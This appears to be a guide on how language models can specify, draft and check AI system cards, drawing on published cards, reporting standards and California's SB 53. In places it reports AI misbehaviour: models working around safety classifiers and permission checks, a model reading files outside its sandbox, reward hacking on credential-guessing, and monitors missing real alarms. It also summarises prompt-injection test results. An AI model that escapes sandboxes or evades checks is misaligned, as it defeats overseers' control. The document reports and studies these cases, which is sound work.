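# Model-written system cards: how to specify, draft, check and train for AI safety documentation

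## What system cards are and what part models play in writing them

A system card is a public report that an AI developer issues when it releases a new system. It describes what the system can do, how staff and outside testers probed it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which safeguards surround it and what risks remain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish similar reports under various names, and the longest now exceed 200 pages. The reports are usually about large language models, which can also help to produce them. A model can draft, reorganise, criticise or score a passage, and Anthropic already includes a model's criticism in some of its published reports.

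### Model cards, system cards, risk reports and safety cases

A model card is a structured description of one trained model, including who built it, what it is for, and how it scored on which tests. A system card is longer and also covers what the developer adds around the model before release, such as filters on dangerous requests and rules about who gets access. In a risk report, the developer argues how large a given risk is across all its models and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

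Developers use these terms inconsistently. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares OpenAI's system cards with a Google DeepMind "model card" and its companion safety report, and with a "Safety & Preparedness Report" from Meta. Anthropic has used both terms in a single document. In the list of corrections at the front of its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the company corrected "model card" to "system card" on 6 February, but four days later, in the same list, it referred to the previous model's document as the "Opus 4.5 model card". It is therefore safer to classify a document by its contents than by its title.

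Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is open to the public with strict safeguards, while vetted users get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

| Document | What a developer could establish with the virology score | What would stay open |
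|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model beat the expert average under stated test conditions | Whether anyone could get that help from the released product |
| System card | What the other tests found, which safeguards apply and why the release went ahead | How much risk all the developer's models pose together |
| Risk report | How likely a catastrophe looks, given the models, the likely attackers and the safeguards | Whether that level is acceptable for a particular use |
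| Safety case | A named use meets a stated standard, provided every supporting claim holds | Every other use, and any danger the authors failed to think of |

Anthropic's own documents fill in the middle rows. In the September card, the company reported the score alongside results from expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, listed the protections it had applied, and called the remaining risk low but not negligible. It referred readers to its risk report for the reasons.

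Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows what such a document adds. The company rated four categories of catastrophic risk and included models it used only internally. It also distinguished the risk its systems add to everyone else's from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. For known chemical and biological weapons, it considered its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, alongside the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which had lighter protections. A weaker model with lighter protections could pose the greater risk, but a card for a single release gives a developer little occasion to make that comparison.

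Sometimes both kinds of document appear for one model on the same day. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview and a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The *Alignment Risk Update* starts with the threat and the specific pathways to harm, then presents the evidence.

A safety case requires still more. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so one model card would almost be enough for both. But they would need separate safety cases, because members of the public using Fable face safeguards that vetted Mythos users do not.

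Readers confused these documents in 2025, when Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included an alignment assessment, a set of tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Critics doubted that such tests would stop the release of a misaligned model. An Anthropic researcher who had helped write the assessment replied that it "is not a safety case". The researcher thought Opus 4 was not aligned well enough for a safety case to rest mostly on its alignment. The case would have to rest mainly on claims about capability, for example that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried its hardest, or if a person with a basic technical background misused it. The researcher had felt nervous while writing and wanted readers to see enough to decide whether they should be nervous too, so a human or machine editor who made the text more reassuring would have undermined its purpose.

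The distinction between a risk report and a safety case is less clear. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic built its argument about misaligned models from numbered claims, a structure that the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* aims to explain. Its arguments about automated research and weapons are more loosely structured. The blogger thezvi went through the claims one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claim 1 is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic concedes that many of the later claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Safety cases also have claims that depend on earlier ones, but Anthropic concludes here with a level of risk ("low") and does not certify any particular use as safe enough. thezvi had expected stronger arguments and was less reassured after reading the report.

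### From two pages to two hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019). The card would accompany a trained model and, in one or two pages, state the model's intended uses and break down its performance by conditions such as the demographic group of the people it was applied to. By the time OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, a single model could write code, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation, and a page or two could no longer cover what might go wrong.

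System cards have grown much longer since then. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, put the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* covered a 244-page card that came six weeks after the previous model. Risk reports have also grown longer. The February 2026 report was a little over 100 pages, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) puts the August one at 186.

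Some of the length of system cards comes from text reused from earlier cards. Willison quoted a line from the Claude 4 card about Anthropic's web crawler, the program that collects training data from public sites: "website operators can easily identify when it has crawled their web pages". The September 2026 card has the same wording, except for one space. A human author gains nothing from retyping such a passage, though somebody still has to confirm that it remains true.

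Frequent publication gives developers another reason to want help. Anthropic issued five system cards in 96 days in 2026, as well as a risk report in August. The first card, for Claude Opus 4.8, was dated 28 May (*System Card*, 2026). The second covered both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and came out on 9 June (Anthropic, 2026). Cards followed for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A sixth card accompanied Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, and Anthropic summarises it on its Transparency Hub, a website of short digests for the public. The documents also have to agree with one another, because Anthropic uses each card to explain whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report.

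### Four jobs for a model

"AI-written documentation" can mean several things, and the evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

A model drafts from evidence when it receives test records and writes a new passage based on them. Researchers have built tools that do this automatically for ordinary model cards. The typical failure is a fluent statement that no record supports.

Rearranging starts from text that people have already approved. The model condenses a chapter into a summary, moves a finding to where readers will look for it, or makes the terms consistent. The facts should stay the same, but they sometimes change, whether a person or a model does the work. The executive summary of Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while Section 2.4 of the card described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June,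 sixteen days after the card's date. Other errors could be harder to notice. For example, an editor could copy a later claim from the August risk report into a summary word for word but leave out the condition that Claim 1 must hold.

A model that reviews a draft lists objections, and people decide what to do about them. The review's value depends heavily on whether the model sees the underlying evidence or only the prose. Once the document is finished, a model can grade it against a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. Developers can use the scores to compare two drafts or train a better drafting model, but grading does not itself correct the document. Using one model for several of these tasks is a problem because models tend to rate text more favorably when they or closely related models wrote it.

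Developers have disclosed very little about the part models play in writing system cards, and nearly all of what is public concerns reviewing. Anthropic's September card has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". The August risk report also includes an official review by Claude. thezvi cites that review for its warning that staff who know what a test measures may end up managing the measurement.

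No system card or risk report from a major developer, including Anthropic's cards and its August 2026 report, is publicly known to name a model as its drafter. This finding rests on the absence of any announcement, so a long appendix could still contain a line about drafting tools that no one has noticed. The uncertainty is greatest for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for which no published model review has been found either. None of the four companies has announced that it uses a model to rearrange its cards or to grade the finished ones. The digests on Anthropic's Transparency Hub are rearranged text, but a person could have written them as easily as a model.

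None of this shows that people wrote every sentence themselves. Anthropic's early report on misalignment risk, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), lists four human authors and two internal reviewers, and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also reviewed it. Readers can learn from the list who is responsible for the text, but not whether a model helped write it, since a developer that used a model for first drafts could list its staff in the same way.

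Models already shape the evidence for a system card before anyone starts writing it. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 monitor much of the company's internal use of its models. A second stage filters out false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. Even a card written entirely by people can therefore contain findings that a model selected and summarised.

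### Accurate, useful, checkable

People who ask whether a model can write a good system card usually mean one that is accurate, useful or checkable. A document can have any of these qualities without the others. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. It is accurate when its evidence record supports it. The evidence record is the stored entry behind the claim, which lists the test, the model version, the settings, the raw counts and the person responsible. A claim is useful when it helps a reader decide something, and checkable when a reader can trace it to evidence and test it.

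In the September card, Anthropic reported that it had found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", where a completion is one response from the model. Even if the company's logs support this figure, an outsider cannot check it without the logs or the total number of completions. The upper limit would be 1,000 cases if Anthropic monitored ten million completions, and 100,000 if it monitored a billion. The monitors also miss cases. By thezvi's reading of the August report, the second stage of monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the real alarms in two tests. Anthropic was right to write that its monitoring "caught" these cases, since others may have gone undetected, but a model editing the paragraph could easily drop that word.

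The test of political even-handedness that Anthropic summarises for Sonnet 5.5 consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Anthropic has released the test as open source, so anyone with access to the model can run it and check whether the published result holds.

Much of the most important content in these documents is more like the monitoring figure than the political test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, and finds that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Samadi wants readers to be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where they can't,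 Samadi argues, the document may still be candid and detailed, but it gives the public only a summary of the institution's judgement.

A claim can be accurate without being useful. After the June correction, the summary of the Fable 5 card matched the section it summarised, but thezvi doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating "very low" risk from "low" or "medium". In the August risk report, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and repeated the rating in the September card. Readers can tell that the company has become more worried, but not by how much.

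## Specifying the document: required contents and the conventions of different teams

A model needs to be told what a system card must contain before it drafts one. If it is told only to "write the section on biological risk", it will imitate older cards, including their gaps. A usable specification lists the facts readers need, marks the ones the law requires, sets how certain the text may sound and describes the habits of the team that will sign the card. Much of the list of facts already exists for tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

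### What readers need to know about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers earn half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller version. They get no credit for facts that readers must look up in another document. The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a worthless test could get full marks if it were fully described.

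The criteria apply, for example, to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of virology questions in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the test.

Three criteria cover how a test relates to a danger. First, the developer names the capability being tested and the threat it bears on, including the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the help an AI would give. Second, the developer says whether a score could be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent. Full credit for this criterion requires the score ranges, the reasons for them and whether staff chose them before the run. Third, the developer gives a sample question with an answer, redacted if necessary. Anthropic links the VCT to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and it treats any score at or above the expert average as notable,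 but it prints no sample question.

Nine criteria cover the test's design and grading. Every developer should give the number of questions, the answer format, any departure from the method the test's designers recommend, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people grade open-ended answers, readers also need to know the graders' qualifications, how closely they agreed, and the grading process, including whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a model grades the answers, readers need to know its name, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another automated grader.

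In 2025, a benchmark's answer format hid an improvement between two OpenAI models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI gave its o3 model an easier form of the VCT, with one correct option per question. On that form, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped design the test, later gave both models the harder form, in which they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI broke no rule by using the easier form, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the system card.

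Anthropic also changed the VCT to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, and disclosed the effect in September. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order, though Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A drafting model that took one score from an old card and one from the new card could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. The September passage does not give the number of questions. It refers readers to earlier cards for a full description of the VCT, but STREAM does not count descriptions in earlier cards.

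Three more criteria cover elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. The developer reports which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get round them, and what prompts, tools, repeated attempts and resource limits they used. Version labels are easy to get wrong. In Section 2.1.2 of the September card, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in "this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several scores on the tests for known weapons came from an earlier version with safeguards removed. These statements can both be true if "this section" means only a few pages, but Anthropic does not say which version produced the 0.58. A drafting model could not work this out unless each score in the evidence record had its own version label.

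The results need a summary statistic, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs behind it, and scores under other test conditions, or a statement that no others were tested. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum can reveal a single dangerous answer, which could matter more than a hundred harmless ones. In September, Anthropic plotted VCT means with 95% confidence intervals.

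STREAM has five criteria for the comparison point, and which apply depends on whether people took the test. If they did, the developer reports their number, qualifications, recruitment and scores, any differences between their test and the model's, and the time, resources and incentives they had. If nobody did, the developer explains why and offers another point of comparison. For the VCT, Anthropic gives only the experts' average. It gives more detail for an RNA sequence design task, which 57 people from the leading edge of the American labour market for machine-learning biology had attempted. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and the models had a two-hour limit on using tools. For a separate test on virus shells, Anthropic says no human baseline is available and compares its models with ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences.

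Under the remaining criteria, which cover interpretation, the developer states its conclusion and which evidence drove it, what evidence would have changed it, how performance may improve over the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and what they disagreed about. Anthropic's September section on chemical and biological risk is strong on the conclusion, but it omits a forecast of performance and how long staff had to consider the results. It lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons, which comes close to showing what would have changed the conclusion, but it doesn't specify a test result that would have done so.

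Some of these facts could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the details of biological tests into three levels of disclosure. High-level findings and results on public benchmarks are normally published, fully specified threat models go to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. The level can also depend on the result. Staff therefore need to label each evidence record with its disclosure level before giving it to the drafting model, because a model given details of a vulnerability may include them in the text.

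### Who did the testing, and which score it was

A developer could satisfy most of STREAM without telling readers who paid the testers or what access they had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of context: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits throughout.

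Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, so a developer who says that nobody reviewed the work, and explains why, gets a 2 for review. A model trained on these reports would have seen almost no sentences about payment, so the specification has to require one.

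Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations itself. For the RNA task, it sent the outputs to the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which graded them against the rubric it uses for human candidates. These details are useful to readers, and Staufer and colleagues would also disclose how Anthropic chose Dyno and on what terms. If an outside tester has published its own account, the drafting model should have that too. SecureBio, for example, has released reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

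A second problem is that one benchmark name can cover several measurements. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces each score through up to five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. A drafting model is less likely to compare two scores that share only a name if the evidence record includes the full path for each.

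Reuel and colleagues also built a tool that applies their scheme to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The tool draws on structured databases, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer disclosed it deep in a long PDF. Even then, the setting's absence from the databases would be a reason to have a drafting model produce the structured record along with the prose.

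### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the contents as the model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessment results, third-party evaluations and risk reduction measures. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a system card can serve as the report.

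These summaries are too coarse to paste into a specification. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a less demanding report for developers that make under $500 million, a distinction missing from Latham & Watkins's short list. The specification should quote the statute's wording for the relevant class of developer. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

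The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine says the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own published safety framework. According to the California Assembly analysis, the act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Statements about compliance are especially risky when a model drafts them, because they can sound like boilerplate. A model can write "We completed every evaluation our framework requires" without any record that someone checked the required evaluations. A developer that published that sentence unchecked might struggle to show that it was reasonable.

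Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, the Code's counterpart to a system card. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the Californian and European regimes, but the documents have different readers. A regulator can receive details that a public card has to leave out, so the specification must state which document the model is writing.

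### Three laboratories on biological risk

Laboratories differ in which of these facts they usually include. Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to one report each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report released | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
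| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Human scores for the VCT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for the VCT | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |

No laboratory was ahead on everything. Google DeepMind reported uncertainty, which the others omitted, but it compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of those comparisons was unfair to the experts because they had taken the harder form of the VCT. Even so, Google DeepMind's report showed readers that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

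In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted across the three reports, 16 were partly met by at least one laboratory, so the laboratories could have closed many of the gaps by copying one another's best practices. A drafting model can't learn from past cards how to meet the other seven, which include a full account of elicitation, because none of the reports had a good example of them.

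All three graders had also helped write STREAM, and they admit that reasonable people could score some items differently. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing. The results describe practice in 2025 and may not hold for OpenAI or Google DeepMind now. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, has the VCT confidence intervals that its 2025 card lacked.

The September chemical and biological evaluations take up about 16 pages, and Anthropic includes many unwelcome and ambiguous results. In a test of designing DNA that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic adds that the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not, and that the company intends to drop the test. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, seven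 of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, and giving the raw count lets readers see how small the group was.

The wording of the verdict is less consistent. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that the model "has" the capability to help with known weapons. In the findings, Anthropic says that this capability is hard to establish with full confidence and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having it. After the test results, it says the model "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards are the same in each case, but a reader who quotes the summary will sound much surer than one who quotes the statement after the results. A model asked to shorten this section could use any of the three wordings. It is safer for the people who made the judgement to write one sentence and the model to copy it word for word wherever the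 verdict appears.

### Three teams inside one card

Writing conventions also vary within a laboratory. The September card has 31 pages on risk thresholds, 49 on alignment and 40 on capabilities, and each part needs a different kind of writing.

In the threshold section, Anthropic argues for a different judgement from the one the scores alone would suggest. Mythos 5.1 beat the experts' average on the VCT and scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark. Anthropic still concludes that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. It bases this on the observations of people who worked with the model. They saw it offer few new ideas, make over-optimistic plans, sometimes misreport findings from real papers and state guesses as figures. In the capabilities section, most headings are benchmark names and the main information is the scores.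 A model that had learned from those pages would put the virology results in a table beside the human average. Readers would learn that Mythos 5.1 beats experts and might never reach the reasons for Anthropic's conclusion.

The alignment section covers events that matter even if they happen once. For example, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic acknowledges that its own alignment tests missed this and other recent cases that external evaluators caught. A writer accustomed to score tables would report a rate close to zero. A writer accustomed to threshold arguments might weigh the incident and find the overall risk low. Both would leave out the most useful fact for readers, which is that the company's own tests missed something.

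Model names can also be inconsistent between sections. Anthropic attributes the sandbox incident to Mythos 5.1 in the executive summary but to Fable 5.1 in the alignment section. Their safeguards differ, so a drafting model's inputs need to specify which configuration the partner was testing.

Alignment teams tend to lead with a striking case, which can mislead readers in a report of scores. On the RNA task, one of Mythos 5.1's eight runs predicted results better than the best human participant. "Mythos 5.1 beats the best human" would be true of that run, but Anthropic's benchmark for beating the top participant uses the average of all eight. The single run is still worth reporting as evidence of what the model can do at its best, provided it is labeled as one run of eight.

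A table can mislead even when it is the right format. Anthropic used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, to test its models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In coding tasks with extended thinking on, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5. The table alone makes Fable look much weaker because it doesn't show that Fable hands a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter triggers. Opus answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and none of the 369 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack. The 9.26% is useful to a customer because it measures the whole system, but for the same reason it is the wrong figure for comparing models.

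### One finding in two styles

A change of style should leave the facts and the certainty alone. Anthropic's test of prompt injection in computer use, where the model operates a screen, is small enough to show this in full. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. A team that prefers tables could write:

> In computer use tests with extended thinking on and injection probes off, 2 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) succeeded against Opus 5. This difference is indistinguishable from noise. The successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in 2 of the 14 scenarios, and one of them came through the fallback model. Those on Opus 5 all occurred in one scenario. The attacker trained on these scenarios.

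A team that argues towards judgements could write:

> These results do not show that Fable 5.1 resists computer-use attacks better than Opus 5, because the difference between them is indistinguishable from noise. With extended thinking on and injection probes off, an attacker trained on the 14 test scenarios succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), once in each of two scenarios. It succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 (0.18%), all in one scenario. One of the two successes against Fable 5.1 came through the fallback model.

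The second version states the conclusion first and is longer, but a reader could reconstruct the first version from it. Both include Anthropic's statement about noise without weakening it.

A third version, "Fable 5.1 cuts successful attacks by 60%", is arithmetically correct but should never appear, because it hides how few attacks succeeded and presents noise as an improvement. An editor who preferred Opus 5 could mislead readers in the other direction by reporting only the scenarios, where Fable 5.1 failed in two and Opus 5 in one. The specification should therefore list the facts that must be reported together, which here are the counts, the scenarios, the comparison, the fallback and the noise.

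### The instructions, and what a template cannot foresee

Put together, the instructions for one test result could be quite short. For the VCT they might read:

> Write the VCT entry for the chemical and biological section. Readers will use it to judge whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Give the number of questions, the answer format and any change since the last card. State the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits used. Report the mean, the 95% interval and the number of runs. Say who the human experts were, how many took part and under what conditions. Take each value from the attached records and put the record's number after it. If a record lacks a value, write "not recorded". Do not use values from earlier cards. Copy the approved verdict exactly, and follow the threshold team's style sheet. Then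 list anything important in the records that these instructions did not ask for.

The opening lines follow advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED. The paper's first recommendation is to state the intent of an evaluation and the uses it should inform. If the model is given the reader's question, it has some basis for deciding what to put first.

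The "not recorded" option addresses a weakness in ready-made forms. McCaslin and colleagues supply a template in which the developer chooses between "some" and "no" notable disagreements about the results, and between "was" and "was not" for whether staff registered their interpretation in advance. A person filling in the form can ask a colleague, but a drafting model with no record either way still has to choose. It may write "no notable disagreements arose" because that reads more smoothly, even if two biologists argued for a week and nobody wrote it down. With "not recorded" as a third option, the model can refer the question back to the staff.

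This specification is a proposal, and no published experiment shows that it improves a real system card. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a near-final version of STREAM, then clarified its wording. This tested whether people apply the criteria consistently, not whether a drafting model writes a better report when given them.

The main argument for a common template is that it makes gaps visible. If the template had included a field for human scores, readers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report would have seen that it was empty. A template also makes it harder to drop a test quietly after a bad result. Anthropic announced that it would retire the DNA screening test and still reported the latest score. A rule could require every developer to report the latest score for any test it plans to retire.

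However, a template covers only what its writers anticipated. STREAM covers benchmarks and leaves out red teaming, yet Anthropic's September verdict on new weapons rests heavily on red teaming. A drafting model that treated the 28 criteria as the whole job could satisfy them all and still omit the decisive evidence. No standard form would have included a question about whether any training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Anthropic found that some had, and that related cheating then spread to other environments. It had to remove the affected environments from later training runs. A standard form also would not have prompted Gray Swan's correction to earlier cards, in which runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

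Forms also take time to complete. Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed cards because, they argue, manual checklists duplicate work and developers have rarely adopted them. A drafting model weakens their objection to checklists because it can quickly fill in routine fields from the records. It also makes superficial compliance easier, since it can produce a plausible sentence for every box.

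A short compulsory core followed by an open part works better, and the core should be updated as important items emerge in the open part. STREAM already has developers describe the model version and the active safeguards, but it has no field for the share of answers that came from a different model, which might have seemed an odd thing to ask for in 2025. That share was 95% for Fable 5.1's coding results, and nobody could interpret the score without knowing it.

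## Drafting the document from test records

Once a team has a specification, a model can turn test results into text. The work has five steps: collect the evidence records, retrieve the ones a section needs, write claims tied to those records, mark what is missing, and assemble the passages. Researchers have built systems that do most of these steps for ordinary model cards, working from public papers and code. Nobody has published a test of such a system on a frontier developer's system card.

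### One record, three sentences

Staff should create each record when the test runs, because settings are hard to reconstruct weeks later. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a format that splits an evaluation into two linked records. The run record lists the source of the result, the model and evaluation software that produced it, and the scores. The other record holds the outcome for each question. The run record has separate dates for the evaluation and for the creation of the record, so readers can easily spot an old result in a new file. The format doesn't allow extra top-level fields, so a developer who wants to store a disclosure level or a dissenting opinion may need a companion file.

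The following record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | VIR-07 |
| Test | Virology, 60 questions |
| Model version | Release candidate 2 |
| Runs | 3 |
| Correct answers | 41 of 60, averaged over the runs |
| Score in each run | (empty) |
| Human baseline | None collected |

The biology section needs this record and the verdict that staff have approved, but not the coding scores. With those in hand, a model could write:

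> Release candidate 2 answered an average of 41 of 60 questions correctly (68%) over three runs. We collected no human baseline for this test, so the score does not show how the model compares with experts. Scores for individual runs: not recorded. [VIR-07]

This is a faithful draft. A worse one invents a comparison:

> Release candidate 2 answered 68% of the questions correctly over three runs, well above the level of human experts. [VIR-07]

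The score is right and the citation leads to a real record, but the record contains nothing about experts. The model could have taken the comparison from an older card that gives an expert average for a different virology test.

Another bad draft hides the missing baseline:

> Release candidate 2 achieved a solid 68% on the virology test over three runs. [VIR-07]

Deleting "solid" would leave nothing false in the sentence, but readers still wouldn't learn that nobody knows how well people do on these questions, and many would assume that 68% is high. A reviewer who compares each claim with the record will miss this omission. To catch it, the developer needs a rule that the text always includes the human baseline, even when the entry is "none collected".

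The two gaps in the record need different treatment. Staff know that nobody took the test, so the model can state that there is no baseline. The field for individual runs may be empty only because somebody forgot to copy the numbers, so the model should ask for them before the card goes out saying "not recorded".

Ordinary software can handle most of the assembly. It can put the passages in order, copy the approved verdict wherever it belongs, and flag any score that appears with two different values. The record numbers stay in the working draft so that reviewers can follow them to the test records.

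### Finding the right evidence

A model can read a few dozen records at once, but when there are thousands, it needs a way to select which ones to read. Selection was the main concern of CardGen, an early system that Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*. They also built CardBench, a dataset of 4,829 model cards written by people, plus a smaller set of cards for datasets. They collected the cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and linked them to the related papers and code repositories.

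CardGen writes a card by answering 31 questions, grouped into seven sections. A language model breaks each question into smaller ones and uses the paper's headings to pick the sections likely to contain the answer. It then guesses the answer from its own knowledge, and the system searches those sections for passages that resemble the guess. The model writes its answer from the closest matches. The guess helps because it usually resembles the right passage more than the question does. When Liu and colleagues left out the guess, most scores fell, but faithfulness to the sources on the question about bias and risks rose slightly, from 46.4 to 49.0. Guessing seems a poor way to search for the result of an unpublished test, since the model has no knowledge to guess from.

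People then scored 50 sets of cards. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the seven models, averaged 6.56 for accuracy and 7.28 for completeness, while the human-written cards averaged 6.66 and 1.92. The human cards in this sample were unusually concise rewrites by Hugging Face staff, and a generated card typically ran to more than 4,000 words, so the completeness gap reflects length as much as skill. Still, human authors do leave out unwelcome topics. Only 31% of 2,495 human-written cards mentioned a weakness or limitation.

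All seven models also scored lower on risks than on results. GPT-4, grading its own answers for faithfulness, gave them 86 on results and 64 on bias, risks and limitations. Risks were not always the weakest topic, since GPT-4 scored slightly lower, at 63, on how to use a model directly.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can identify which part of a card a passage belongs to, using 276 decisions on which two experts had agreed. Tools that rank passages by similarity put a correct match first less than 14% of the time. Language models that read the passage and chose from a list were correct 54% to 64% of the time. Because even the best model got more than a third wrong, staff have good reason to label each record with its section when they create it.

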